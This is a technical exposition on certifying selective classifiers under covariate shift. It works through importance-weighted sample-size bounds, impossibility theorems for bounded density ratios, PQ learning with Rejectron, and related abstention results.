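In the familiar–unfamiliar example, the threshold that answers every familiar question and half of the unfamiliar ones has 70% coverage, and the mean of Z is −0.01. The variance of Z is 0.218, and familiar questions contribute less than a tenth of it. With 50 thresholds and δ = 0.05, log(2/δ′) is about 9. If a sample of 100,000 labelled questions had exactly this mean and variance, the allowance for sampling error would be 0.007 and U would be −0.003, so the threshold would pass. With 30,000, the allowance would be 0.0135 and U would be above zero, so the threshold would fail.

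If the labelled questions came from this year instead, about 23,000 would be enough at this threshold. The shift raises that to 51,000.

### Why a certificate can be trusted

For any fixed threshold, each of the three bounds fails with probability at most δ′. There are three bounds per threshold, so by the union bound the probability that any bound on the whole grid fails is at most

3 × (number of thresholds) × δ / (4 × number of thresholds) = 3δ/4.

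Suppose none of the bounds fails. Then any threshold that passes the risk test satisfies E_P[w S (L − α)] ≤ U ≤ 0. If it also passes the coverage test, its true coverage is positive and at least β, and dividing the risk inequality by coverage shows that its selective risk is at most α. Both limits hold at every threshold that passes both tests, so the procedure may choose any such threshold after seeing the results. A false certificate requires at least one bound to fail, which happens with probability below δ.

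The proof requires independent samples, exact weights, covariate shift, and a score and grid fixed without looking at the certification data. Fixing the grid in advance adds little to the required sample size, which grows only logarithmically with the number of thresholds. Going from 50 thresholds to 1,000 raises log(2/δ′) from 9.0 to 12.0, so the operator needs about a third more data. The operator can therefore use a grid fine enough to get close to the frontier.

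Because all the bounds hold at once, the operator doesn't need to set a coverage floor beforehand. The highest coverage bound among thresholds that pass the risk test exceeds the true frontier with probability at most δ. If a customer asked for 60% coverage but the data supported only 55%, the operator could offer 55% without rerunning the analysis on new data.

### How many samples are enough

Theorem 7 in Liu and colleagues' preprint gives sample sizes at which the procedure certifies with probability at least 1 − δ. Write s for the slack, κ for the frontier margin, V for the variance of Z at a suitable threshold, and ℓ for log(number of thresholds / δ). The risk test needs

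n ≥ C [Vℓ/(κs)² + Bℓ/(κs)],

and the coverage test needs either

m ≥ C βℓ/s² or n ≥ C [Bβℓ/s² + Bℓ/s].

The theorem does not specify the constant C. The slack must be at most a fixed fraction of the floor and small enough for the margin condition to hold. The grid must also meet the earlier condition, which puts one threshold at least s/4 above the floor with an error budget of at least κs/8.

The power proof compares these distances with the sampling error. With high probability, U exceeds the true mean of Z by at most

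3√(2V log(2/δ′)/n) + 11B log(2/δ′)/(n − 1).

If this is at most κs/8, the threshold passes the risk test. It passes the coverage test if the coverage bound falls short of the true coverage by at most s/4. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the leading terms contain (κs)² and s². Halving the slack s quadruples both sample requirements, while halving the margin κ quadruples only the labelled data required for the risk test.

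The floor β affects the sample requirements through the variance. When coverage is near a small floor, the predictor abstains on most inputs, so coverage has variance of at most about 2β. Similarly, V is at most about 2Bβ. If B is fixed, the number of labelled samples required for risk is then proportional to βℓ/(κs)².

The theorem is better for seeing how costs scale than for planning a purchase. In the familiar–unfamiliar example, the frontier is 80%, the floor is 60%, and κ is 0.10, so κs is 0.02. A threshold at 65% coverage satisfies the conditions. Putting its variance into the bound from the proof gives about 5 million labelled questions. Much of that comes from assuming an error budget of only κs/8 = 0.0025, when this threshold has 0.015. Applying the procedure's formulas directly gives far smaller numbers:

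| Coverage at threshold | Selective risk | Labelled questions for the risk test | Unlabelled questions for the coverage test | Labelled questions for coverage instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 17.1% | 15,300 | 12,600 | 27,300 |
| 65% | 17.7% | 22,400 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| 70% | 18.6% | 51,000 | 740 | 2,200 |
| 75% | 19.3% | 205,000 | 380 | 1,200 |

At these sizes, a sample whose averages equal their expected values would just pass, so each test has roughly an even chance of succeeding. The sizes again assume 50 thresholds and δ = 0.05. Moving the threshold from the frontier towards the floor makes risk easier to certify and coverage harder.

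### Which data to buy

At 65% coverage, the operator needs no unlabelled questions from this year. The risk test already requires 22,400 labelled questions, and 6,000 of those are enough to certify coverage. The coverage estimate doesn't use the labels, since w and S depend only on the input, so unlabelled questions from last year would work equally well.

In the theorem's notation, and ignoring lower-order terms, estimating coverage from the labelled data requires no extra labelled samples when Bβ/s² is smaller than V/(κs)², or equivalently when Bβ is smaller than V/κ². Here those two values are 1.8 and 18.5. Since κ is often small, the risk test will often require more labelled data than coverage does, and unlabelled target data are then optional. This applies only when the weights are known, because otherwise the operator cannot use source inputs to estimate target coverage.

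Unlabelled questions can still save money by making a lower threshold usable. Suppose the operator has 16,000 labelled questions and 2,000 unlabelled ones. At the 62% threshold, the labelled questions are enough to certify risk, but neither set is large enough to certify coverage. At the 65% threshold, the labelled questions are enough to certify coverage but not risk. The operator can either collect about 10,600 more unlabelled questions and use the 62% threshold, or label about 6,400 more questions from last year and use the 65% threshold. Collecting unlabelled questions is cheaper if labelling a question costs more than about 1.7 times as much as collecting an unlabelled one.

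Unlabelled data cannot reduce the labelled requirement below about 12,300 questions, because the risk test would need that many even for a threshold at exactly 60% coverage.

If some thresholds pass the coverage test but none of them passes the risk test, the operator should collect more labelled source data. If thresholds pass the risk test but their coverage bounds are below the floor, unlabelled target data are the natural choice, though labelled source data can substitute for them. Both recommendations assume that the floor is below the frontier. If it is above, the same refusals occur, and more data of either kind will not help. The operator may not be able to tell from the test results alone whether there are too few labels or the classifier is not good enough.

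In their simulations, Liu and colleagues omit the labelled route to coverage. This leaves only two bounds per threshold, so each can have a failure probability of δ / (2 × number of thresholds), and the union bound still gives a total of δ. They also replace B with the largest weight that actually occurs. Their certification rates are therefore for a slightly different procedure from the one in Theorem 7.

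### Only the answered inputs add variance

A common way to judge importance weights is the effective sample size, n (E_P[w])² / E_P[w²], which is n / E_P[w²] because the weights average to 1 on the source. It estimates how many unweighted target samples would be as informative as the n weighted ones. For selective risk, it can be misleading, because it includes inputs the system will never answer. When S = 0, Z is zero however large the weight. Since |L − α| is at most 1, the variance of Z satisfies

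V ≤ E_P[w² S].

Suppose the source has three groups, with shares of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and weights of 1, 5 and 0. Each group's share of the target is its source share times its weight, so the first two groups each make up half of the target and the third is absent. Answering only one of the first two groups therefore gives 50% coverage. With 1,000 labelled samples, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 3, or about 333, whichever group the system answers.

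| Group answered | Coverage | E_P[w²S] | E_P[w²S] / (E_P[wS])² | Labelled samples in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 500 |
| Weight 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 10 | 100 |

Dividing 1,000 by the normalised second moment gives 500 for the group with weight 1 and 100 for the group with weight 5, which are the numbers of labelled samples in those groups. The effective sample size of 333 is therefore too low for the group with weight 1 and too high for the group with weight 5. If the two groups had the same error rate, the variance of Z would be close to five times as large for the group with weight 5, and certifying its risk would take about five times as much labelled data once n is large.

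The lower-order term in U does not share this property, because it contains B, the largest weight over all inputs. For the group with weight 1, the procedure would use B = 5 even though no answered input has a weight above 1. With known weights, the operator could replace B at each threshold with the largest weight among the inputs answered at that threshold, and the bound would remain valid.

The normalised ratio is only a heuristic, however. Liu and colleagues have not proved that two problems with the same effective sample size and the same frontier can require different amounts of labelled data. The upper bound on V can also be loose. At the 70% threshold in the familiar–unfamiliar example, E_P[w²S] is 1.1 while V is 0.218, so an operator planning from the second moment alone would overestimate the leading term in the required sample size by a factor of five.

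## Why a bound on the density ratio is not enough

An operator who doesn't know the exact weights may still be confident of an upper limit B on them, for instance that no kind of question is more than three times as common this year as last year. It would be convenient if B and large enough samples from both years could replace the weights.

Liu and colleagues prove that a bound on the density ratio is not enough. Their Theorem 6 sets the risk limit and the coverage floor both at 50% and holds for any B ≥ 2 and any δ ≤ 1/8. For any sample sizes n and m, and any valid procedure that assumes only that w ≤ B, there is a combination of source, target and true error rates for which the frontier is 75% but the procedure refuses at least half the time. It refuses this often even though the floor is 25 percentage points below the frontier.

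### One pair of cells

Suppose two narrow kinds of question, or cells, were equally common last year. The classifier errs on 75% of questions in one cell and 25% in the other, so its error rate on the pair was 50%. This year one cell has a weight of 1.5 and the other 0.5. The pair is as common as before, but three quarters of its questions now come from the heavier cell.

The target error rate on the pair is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5% if the heavier cell is the bad one, and 37.5% if it is the good one.

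Labelled questions from last year show which cell in a pair is bad, and unlabelled questions from this year show which is heavier. With a single pair, a modest number of each would be enough to tell whether the bad cell is the heavier one. With millions of pairs, a typical labelled question falls in a pair where the operator has no question from this year, so it doesn't help determine whether bad cells are heavy. Only pairs with questions from both samples provide that evidence.

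The same difficulty appears in the risk condition, which requires E_P[w S (η − α)] to be at most zero. Labels give information about η and target inputs give information about w, but the condition depends on their product.

### An infeasible family and a feasible one

The proof builds two families of worlds from such pairs. Each world has three blocks of questions, and a threshold answers them from left to right:

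| | Safe block | Paired band | Risky block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source and of target | 25% | 31.25% | 43.75% |
| Target error rate if heavy cells are bad | 46.9% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Target error rate if heavy cells are good | 46.9% | 37.5% | 75% |

The weight is 1 in the safe and risky blocks. The band consists of K small cells grouped into K/2 pairs, and a fair coin flip determines which cell in each pair is bad. The bad cell is the heavier one in the first family and the lighter one in the second. The error rates used here are 25 points above and below the limit, but the theorem also covers smaller gaps.

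In the first family no certificate can be true, because the frontier is 43.75%, below the 50% floor. Answering the cells with 25% error, which make up only 7.8% of the target, leaves 0.0195 of error budget, and the safe block adds 0.0078. Every other question has a 75% error rate and uses 0.25 of budget per unit of coverage, so the classifier can answer only another 10.9% of the target. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by checking the possible thresholds directly. They find that any threshold that meets the floor makes the classifier answer so many whole pairs that their excess errors outweigh what the safe block saves.

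In the second family, a threshold at the end of the band answers 56.25% of questions with an error rate of 41.7%, well within both limits. The remaining budget of 0.047 is enough to answer risky questions that make up another 18.75% of the target, so the frontier is at 75%.

The theorem holds for every finite grid that contains the thresholds at 56.25% and 75%, so the choice of grid does not cause the difficulty. Coverage does not cause it either, because the threshold at the end of the band has 56.25% coverage in both families.

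With exact weights, the second family would be easy to certify. For a grid of just these two thresholds, with B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formulas for known weights give a roughly even chance of passing each test using about 1,800 labelled questions and no unlabelled ones.

### Counting coincidences

It remains to show that samples from the two families look alike. The labelled sample on its own has the same distribution in both families, because a fair coin places the bad cell in each pair. The unlabelled sample on its own also has the same distribution in both. Any difference must therefore come from pairs that contain both a labelled question and a target question.

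Even when the labelled question and the target question lie in the same cell, they give only weak evidence about which family is the true one. If the labelled question was answered wrongly, the first family becomes more likely, but only by odds of 5 to 3.

A question from either sample falls in a given pair with probability 0.625/K. There are nm ways to match a labelled question with a target question and K/2 pairs in which they could meet, so the expected number of coincidences is

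nm × (K/2) × (0.625/K)² ≈ 0.195 nm/K.

With 1,000 questions in each sample and 20 million cells, the expected number of coincidences is about 0.01, so the chance of seeing any is at most 1%. When there are none, the data have exactly the same distribution in both families. A procedure that is valid at δ = 0.05 certifies at most 5% of the time in the first family, where every certificate is false. It can therefore certify at most 6% of the time, on average, in the second family, barely more than the 5% it could reach by ignoring the data.

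The theorem only requires the chance of a coincidence to be at most 1/4, which is true once K is at least 0.78 nm. The probability of certifying, averaged over the second family, is then at most 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, so the procedure must refuse at least half the time in some world. This is a form of the two-point method, which compares situations that can't be distinguished using the data.

Liu and colleagues use a longer argument at this step. They bound the information from each coincidence and then average over the number of coincidences, which leads to a number of cells K exponential in nm. Any finite K is enough for their purpose, but the hard worlds don't need that many cells.

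### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers a single operating point, with both limits at 50%. Its hard worlds also need more cells as the sample grows. It gives no rate for weights of fixed complexity, such as weights that are constant on each of 1,000 known cells.

The coincidence count partly fills this last gap. With K cells, even an operator who knows every cell boundary needs nm to exceed about 1.28K to certify each world in the second family at least half the time. For a million cells and two samples of equal size, each sample needs at least 1,130 questions. The condition is necessary, but nothing here shows that it is sufficient.

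A variation on the argument removes the other two restrictions. The risk limit is again 20% and the floor 60%, and the operator knows only that w is at most 3. In one possible world, the mix of questions has not changed and the classifier errs on 10% of every kind of question. In another, questions fall into tiny groups of ten equally common cells, and in each group the classifier always errs on one randomly chosen cell and never on the other nine. This year the bad cell has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 7/9, so the target error rate is 30%.

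If no two questions from the combined samples fall in the same group, the data have the same distribution in both worlds. For any n and m, making the groups small enough makes this almost certain. Unlabelled questions therefore cannot be used to rule out a shift on so fine a scale, and a valid procedure must allow for all of these alternatives. As a result, it certifies the unshifted system with probability at most δ, however much data it has, even though that system makes only half the errors that the limit permits.

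A bound on the ratio is still worth something. Since no question counts more than B times, the number of errors on the target is at most B times the number on the source:

E_Q[L S] ≤ B · E_P[L S].

An operator with B = 3 could therefore certify a risk of at most 0.20 at 60% coverage by showing that the system wrongly answers at most 0.20 × 0.60 / 3 = 4% of all last year's questions. The system would pass this test only if its classifier were very accurate or B were close to 1.

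### The same obstacle in learning

The theorem comes from one recent preprint, but earlier work on domain adaptation, which studies how to learn a classifier for a target from labelled source data, found a similar barrier. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes two tasks that a learner cannot distinguish using the training data, even though reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly harms it in the other.

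The closest parallel is a theorem by Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states it, the learner knows that the density ratio is at most 2 and that every target input has the same label, which is either 0 or 1. One labelled target example would reveal the answer. With only labelled source data and unlabelled target data on a finite set X of possible inputs, no learner can keep its error below ε with probability 1 − δ in every such problem if

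n + m < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|).

Suppose the source is uniform over X, with half of the inputs labelled 0 and half labelled 1, and the target is uniform over one of these halves. A target input identifies the half only if it also occurs in the labelled sample. With a million possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 775 samples. The paired cells follow the same square-root law when n and m are equal, because both problems require two samples to fall in the same place.

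Even if labels vary smoothly, the learner can still need many samples. Suppose inputs are points in a d-dimensional unit cube and the labelling function has Lipschitz constant λ, meaning that it changes by at most λ per unit of distance. Then (λ + 1)^d replaces |X| in the bound. With 20 features and λ = 3, the learner needs at least 812,000 samples.

Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the required data can be unlabelled. Their algorithm discards labelled source inputs from regions that contain no target samples, then picks the rule with the fewest errors on the rest. When some rule in the class makes no errors on the target, the labelled sample needs to grow only with the richness of the class (its VC dimension), while the unlabelled sample must grow slightly faster than the number of possible inputs.

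A similar approach works for the paired cells if their number stays fixed. With a million cells, 16 million unlabelled questions would put about ten in each pair, which is usually enough to show which cell is heavier. Every labelled question in the band would then be informative. However, the learning result does not carry over directly to certification, because it assumes that an error-free rule exists, whereas an operator has to estimate the error rate of a fixed classifier that makes mistakes.

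### Conditions that make the target average recoverable

Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, estimate the target average of an unknown bounded function from labelled source samples and unlabelled target samples. This problem is closer to the operator's, because the linear risk condition at a fixed threshold is a condition on such an average. They note that no method can solve the problem efficiently in full generality, and look for conditions under which it becomes tractable.

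One condition is that the function belongs to a kernel space, a class of functions in which nearby inputs have related values, and has norm at most M. If the density ratio is also at most B, earlier work shows that about (MB/ε)² labelled and (M/ε)² unlabelled samples are enough for an error of ε. That work uses kernel mean matching, which weights the source sample to resemble the target sample. Adil and Błasiok point out that a naive approach, learning the function on the source and then averaging its predictions over the target, has the same guarantee. Neither method would help in the paired construction, because error rates jump between neighbouring cells.

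Their own results restrict the distributions instead:

| Condition on source and target | Samples sufficient for error ε |
|---|---|
| Both Gaussian in d dimensions and close to each other | of order d²/ε² |
| Both from one exponential family with D parameters | of order B⁴D/ε⁸ |
| Log density ratio in a kernel space with kernel bounded by D | of order B⁴D/ε⁸ |

In the last two rows, B measures the distance between the distributions. Both results use logistic regression to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and convert its output into a density ratio. Another theorem covers any pair of distributions that can each be learned accurately, if the ratio is rarely large on the target. Its algorithm estimates the two densities separately, divides one by the other and discards samples whose estimated ratio is too high. This contradicts a common belief that separate density estimates are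 not good enough.

Under all of these conditions, inputs in one region help to estimate the weight in distant regions. A d-dimensional Gaussian, for example, has about d²/2 parameters, so every target input helps to determine the weight everywhere, and the two samples no longer need points in the same cell. The paired band has a separate coin for every pair, so inputs in one pair don't help to determine the weights in another.

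The sample sizes in these guarantees can still be very large. With an exponent of 8, halving the permitted error multiplies the sufficient sample size by 256. The good threshold in the second family has an error budget of 0.047, and for ε = 0.04 the factor 1/ε⁸ alone is about 150 billion. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so a real problem may need far fewer samples, but an operator cannot use them to decide when to stop collecting data.

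The conditions also have to come from knowledge of the problem, because samples that look Gaussian could equally come from a distribution with a fine paired pattern on top. A certificate that relies on one of these conditions is therefore valid only if the condition is true. Liu and colleagues use a simpler condition. They partition the inputs into a limited number of groups before seeing the data and assume that the weight is constant within each group.

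## Guarantees when the shift is arbitrary

Suppose the operator's company launches a new product, and many of this year's questions are about it. Last year's customers never asked about it, so the density ratio has no bound B, and the operator has no marked questions about the product to weight.

A certificate is still possible if such questions are rare enough. Call A the set of inputs that never occur in the source, and q the share of target inputs that fall in A. Liu and colleagues prove that no amount of data of either kind allows a certificate when

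q > 1 − (1 − α)β.

With α = 0.20 and β = 0.60, the threshold is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%.

Suppose 5,500 of 10,000 questions are about the new product. The floor requires 6,000 answers, and only 4,500 questions are about anything else, so at least 1,500 answers must concern the new product. If the classifier gets all of those wrong, the selective risk is at least 1,500 / 6,000 = 25%, even if every other answer is right. Answering more questions would raise this minimum. If 5,200 questions were about the product, the minimum would be 1,200 / 6,000 = 20%.

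The classifier might instead get every question about the product right. The operator's data would look the same in both cases, because the source sample contains no labels from A and the target sample has no labels at all. Every certificate is false in the bad case, so a valid procedure issues one with probability at most δ. It must therefore refuse just as often in the good case, even though the system may be well within both limits.

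A similar limit holds when the source has very little probability in A rather than none. If one in a million of last year's questions was about the product and the operator has 10,000 marked questions, the chance that any of them is about the product is at most 1%. A procedure that is valid at δ = 0.05 can then certify the good case at most 6% of the time.

Below the threshold, the operator can count every answer in A as wrong and see whether the limits still hold. This works all the way up to 52% only if the classifier makes no errors outside A and the system can answer exactly the share of A that it needs. If the classifier errs at a constant rate outside A, the highest permissible q is lower:

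| Error rate outside A | Highest share of the target in A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52% |
| 5% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 46.7% |
| 15% | 43.5% |
| 20% | 40% |

These figures assume that the operator knows the shares and error rates exactly. With finite samples, the certificate would need some room to spare.

### PQ learning

The impossibility proof assumes that the classifier's error rate in A can take any value, regardless of what happens outside A. But if the correct labels follow a simple rule, the labels in one region can determine the labels in another. Suppose each input is a number, and the correct label is 0 up to some unknown cutoff and 1 above it. If an input of 70 is labelled 1, then the correct label for an input of 150 must also be 1, even if the source distribution contains no inputs above 100.

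Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, build a theory of learning on this idea. They assume that one rule f, from a known class C of VC dimension d, gives the correct label of every source and target input. The learner receives n labelled source inputs and n unlabelled target inputs. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h will answer. PQ learning requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

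Pr_P[x is not in S] + Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x) and x is in S] ≤ ε,

for any source P and any target Q. The first term is the rejection rate on the source, the share of source inputs on which the classifier abstains. The second is the share of all target inputs that it answers wrongly, which differs from selective risk because the denominator includes abstentions.

An operator cares about the rejection rate on the target, but no learner can limit that rate in general, so the guarantee limits the rate on the source instead. If the source labels don't determine the correct label for any target input, the only safe policy is to abstain on all of them. The rejection rate on the target is at most the rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, P and Q. This distance is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs x, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions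 to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common.

Unlabelled target inputs are essential when the shift is arbitrary. Suppose f is 1 on an unknown interval of the line and 0 elsewhere, and every labelled example is a 0. The interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring examples. A learner that abstains on every gap with more than k target inputs, and answers 0 elsewhere, makes at most k errors on the target sample. Without target data, any gap might contain the whole target distribution, so the learner would have to abstain on all the gaps. Almost every new input falls in a gap, even if it comes from the source.

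### How Rejectron decides when to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h in C that fits the labelled source examples.
2. Find another rule c in C that agrees with h on every labelled source input but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining target inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target sample, abstain wherever they disagree and repeat step 2. Otherwise, stop and let h answer everything that remains.

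In one version of the cutoff example, the source inputs lie either between 0 and 30, all labelled 0, or between 70 and 100, all labelled 1. The learner's classifier h has a cutoff of 50, target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and ε is 5%. A cutoff of 30 fits the labels equally well but disagrees with h on the 20% of target inputs between 30 and 50, so the system abstains there. A cutoff of 70 removes another 20% in the same way. No cutoff that fits the labels disagrees with h on the other 60%, so the system answers those inputs and gets them all right. If only 4% of the target inputs had fallen between 30 and 70, the algorithm would have stopped at once and answered everything.

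The bound on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule f fits the labelled data, so it is always a candidate in step 2. When the algorithm stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the target sample, so h is wrong on at most that share. The bound on rejections holds because the algorithm never abstains on a labelled source input. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and S is built from only a few rules in C. A set this simple that contains all n labelled inputs is unlikely to exclude many new source inputs.

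A second algorithm, URejectron, doesn't use the labels. It looks for pairs of rules in C that agree on the source inputs but disagree on many target inputs, and abstains where they disagree. The resulting set S works with any rule in C that fits the labelled data. But URejectron can abstain unnecessarily. In the cutoff example, cutoffs of 100 and 200 agree on every source input, so it would abstain on a large group of target inputs near 150, even though Rejectron would answer them correctly.

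### How many samples PQ learning takes

For Rejectron, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on the source is at most ε* and the share of target inputs answered wrongly is at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 samples of each kind, ε* is 9.9%. The learner can also trade target errors against source rejections. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on source rejections is of order d/(nε), so halving ε, the limit on target errors, roughly doubles it.

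Because of the square root, PQ learning needs more labelled samples than ordinary learning. Without shift, and with labels that follow a rule in C exactly, about d/ε labelled samples are enough for an error of ε. PQ learning needs about d/ε², which is 100 times as many at ε = 1%. No algorithm can avoid this increase for every class, because Goldwasser and colleagues construct classes for which the expected sum of source rejections and target errors is at least a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled target inputs the learner has.

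The need for unlabelled data is less settled. If an adversary chooses the target sample, the learner also needs on the order of d/ε² unlabelled inputs. The proof does not rule out that far fewer would be enough when the target inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Goldwasser and colleagues write that abstention overcomes Ben-David and Urner's negative result, in which the required sample size grows with the number of possible inputs. Abstention does this only when the VC dimension is small. In one of Ben-David and Urner's hard problems, any half of the |X| possible inputs may be labelled 1. A class containing all these labellings has VC dimension |X|/2, so the PQ bound also grows with |X|.

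### What a PQ guarantee means for the coverage floor

If the density ratio is at most B, each rejected source input counts at most B times on the target. A source rejection rate of ε therefore means that the system abstains on at most Bε of the target, so coverage is at least 1 − Bε. Combining this with Rejectron's bound on wrong answers gives

selective risk ≤ 2ε / (1 − Bε).

For B = 3, this is at most 20% when ε is at most 1/13, or 7.7%. Coverage is then at least 76.9%, above the 60% floor. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula for ε* requires about 174,000 labelled source inputs and as many unlabelled target inputs.

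In PQ learning, the operator needs only the bound on the weights. The proof that such a bound is not enough does not apply here, because PQ learning assumes noise-free labels from a class of limited richness, which rules out the paired cells used in that proof.

Under that assumption and a bounded ratio, abstention is unnecessary, because ordinary learning can make the source and target error rates of h as small as the operator likes. PQ learning is more useful when some target inputs have a very high or infinite ratio. If u is the share of target inputs with a ratio above B, coverage is at least 1 − u − Bε. Suppose a quarter of this year's questions concern the new product and the other questions have ratios of at most 3. At ε = 5%, coverage is at least 1 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 60%, and at most 10% of all questions receive wrong answers, so selective risk is at most 10/60, or about 16.7%.

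Without a limit on the ratio, a PQ guarantee is weaker than a coverage floor, because the system can abstain on the entire target and still satisfy it. The system can also answer few questions and get most of them wrong. For example, if wrong answers make up at most 10% of all questions but the system answers only 12%, the selective risk could be as high as 83%.

The operator can turn the guarantee into a certificate by measuring coverage on a fresh unlabelled target sample. Both commitments hold if the lower confidence limit on coverage is at least 60% and 2ε* is at most 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. The probability of a false certificate is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the PQ bound and the coverage estimate. For d = 10, meeting the condition on ε* requires about 297,000 samples of each kind. The certificate is valid under any shift, but coverage is not guaranteed to be high enough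 to issue it.

The limit on source rejections in a PQ guarantee also requires a system to keep answering almost all questions that resemble last year's, however different the new ones are. A coverage floor does not ensure this, because a system can meet a 60% floor while abstaining on every question of a kind that was common last year.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for an adversary who has seen the training data, the classifier h and the algorithm. The adversary starts from a genuine source sample and may replace any number of its inputs. With high probability, the system then answers at most a share ε* of the altered sample wrongly, and the unaltered inputs on which it abstains also make up at most ε* of the sample. In this case

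ε* = √(2d log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n,

or about 5.9% for d = 10 and n = 100,000. This bound covers only the batch that the system classifies, so it is smaller than the one for future inputs.

A small experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues shows why the target inputs matter. They trained classifiers on handwritten lower-case letters and built a test set that was half ordinary letters and half near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had got wrong. There were thousands of these copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that doesn't use target data, rejected 24% of this mixture, barely more than the 21% of ordinary letters it rejected. A classifier that fixes its abstentions in advance can't adjust them when near-copies of the same letter appear repeatedly. On a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, SelectiveNet rejected 46% and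 made few errors. A simplified URejectron, which trained a model to distinguish source from target inputs, had low error and rejected few source inputs on both mixtures.

Liu and colleagues credit Edelman and Goel (2026) with tight bounds on abstention when an adversary injects inputs. Those bounds do not include a coverage floor either.

### Computing cost

Rejectron may take a long time to run even when it needs few samples. In step 2, it has to find a rule in C that agrees with h on the source and disagrees with it on the target. It can do so by building a dataset in which each source input appears n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each remaining target input appears once with the opposite label. It then picks the rule with the fewest errors on this dataset. But there may be no rule in C that fits this data well, and finding the best one can be computationally hard even for simple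 classes.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker tool is enough. A positive reliable learner almost never labels a true 0 as a 1, and it misses few more 1s than the best rule in C that never makes that mistake. A negative one does the same with the labels reversed. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains a classifier on the source and splits the inputs according to its answers. In the part where the answer is 0, it repeats these steps:

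1. Mix source inputs, with their true labels, and remaining target inputs, all labelled 1.
2. Run the positive reliable learner on the mixture.
3. Abstain wherever the learner outputs 1, and stop when this removes little of the remaining target.

The algorithm treats the other part the same way, with the labels reversed. The true rule f makes no false-positive errors on the mixture, since every input labelled 0 is a source input with its true label. As long as f labels many of the remaining target inputs 1, making the classifier's answer of 0 wrong, the reliable learner must find a region to remove. The learner rarely outputs 1 on source inputs whose true label is 0, so the system loses few of them. At an accuracy setting of 0.1, each part takes at most about 46 rounds.

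Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. Given labelled data with one-sided noise, the reduction runs the PQ learner with the inputs labelled 0 as the source and those labelled 1 as the target, then outputs 1 wherever the PQ learner abstains or predicts 1. This produces few false positives because the PQ learner rarely abstains on the source. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

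The equivalence helps show how hard PQ learning is. Parity functions, which report whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s, are efficiently PQ-learnable. The system uses linear algebra to label any input that is a combination of training inputs, and abstains on the rest. No efficient algorithm is known for learning parities from noisy labels, and some cryptography relies on none existing.

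Conjunctions, such as "the message contains all the words on some unknown list", are easy to learn without shift. But an efficient PQ learner for them would yield an efficient learner for any moderately sized "or" of such rules, and whether such a learner exists has been an open question since 1984. In all these models the number of samples needed is polynomial in d, so the obstacle is computing time.

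### Paying a fixed price to abstain

The slow √(d/n) rate comes from limiting source rejections and target errors separately. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid it by returning to Chow's fixed losses, here 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. Their algorithm chooses the probability of abstaining on each target input to minimise the worst loss under any rule in C that fits the labelled source data. This doesn't require knowing P, Q or f.

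The expected loss on the target is at most

c · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n,

where TV is the total variation distance. The second term is the usual cost of learning without shift, and the first is the price of abstaining where the target exceeds the source. A more general bound replaces this with

c · D_k + 2dk log₂(3n) / n, where D_k = Σ_x max(Q(x) − k P(x), 0),

and holds for every k ≥ 1, so the smallest value applies. D_k measures how much of the target exceeds k times the source.

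Take the earlier mix of questions, in which unfamiliar questions rise from 20% to 60%, but assume noise-free labels. D₁ is 0.4, D₂ is 0.2 and D₃ is zero. With c = 0.1 and d = 10, the bounds on expected loss are:

| Samples of each kind | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| 100,000 | 4.4% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

With little data, the best bound allows for abstaining on the excess unfamiliar questions, which the learner can answer once it has more data. But questions about a new product contribute their full share to D_k for every k, so the bound always allows for abstaining on them.

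Dividing the loss bound by c gives a bound on the expected abstention rate. At 100,000 samples, the 1.1% loss bound limits average abstention to 11% of questions. These limits hold only on average over random samples, so they are not a certificate. A bound that holds with high probability must allow an additional loss of order c/√n, because the target sample may by chance contain an unusual number of inputs from the shifted region. Kalai and Kanade do prove a high-probability bound with the fast rate against an adversary who replaces some of the test inputs, but it includes an added loss of c times the share of inputs replaced.

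### Refusing the whole target

Sometimes an operator only wants to know whether the old classifier can safely answer every input. In 2023, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced a model for this called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner examines the unlabelled target sample and either rejects the whole sample or accepts it and returns a classifier with low error on the target. It must accept when the source and target inputs have the same distribution.

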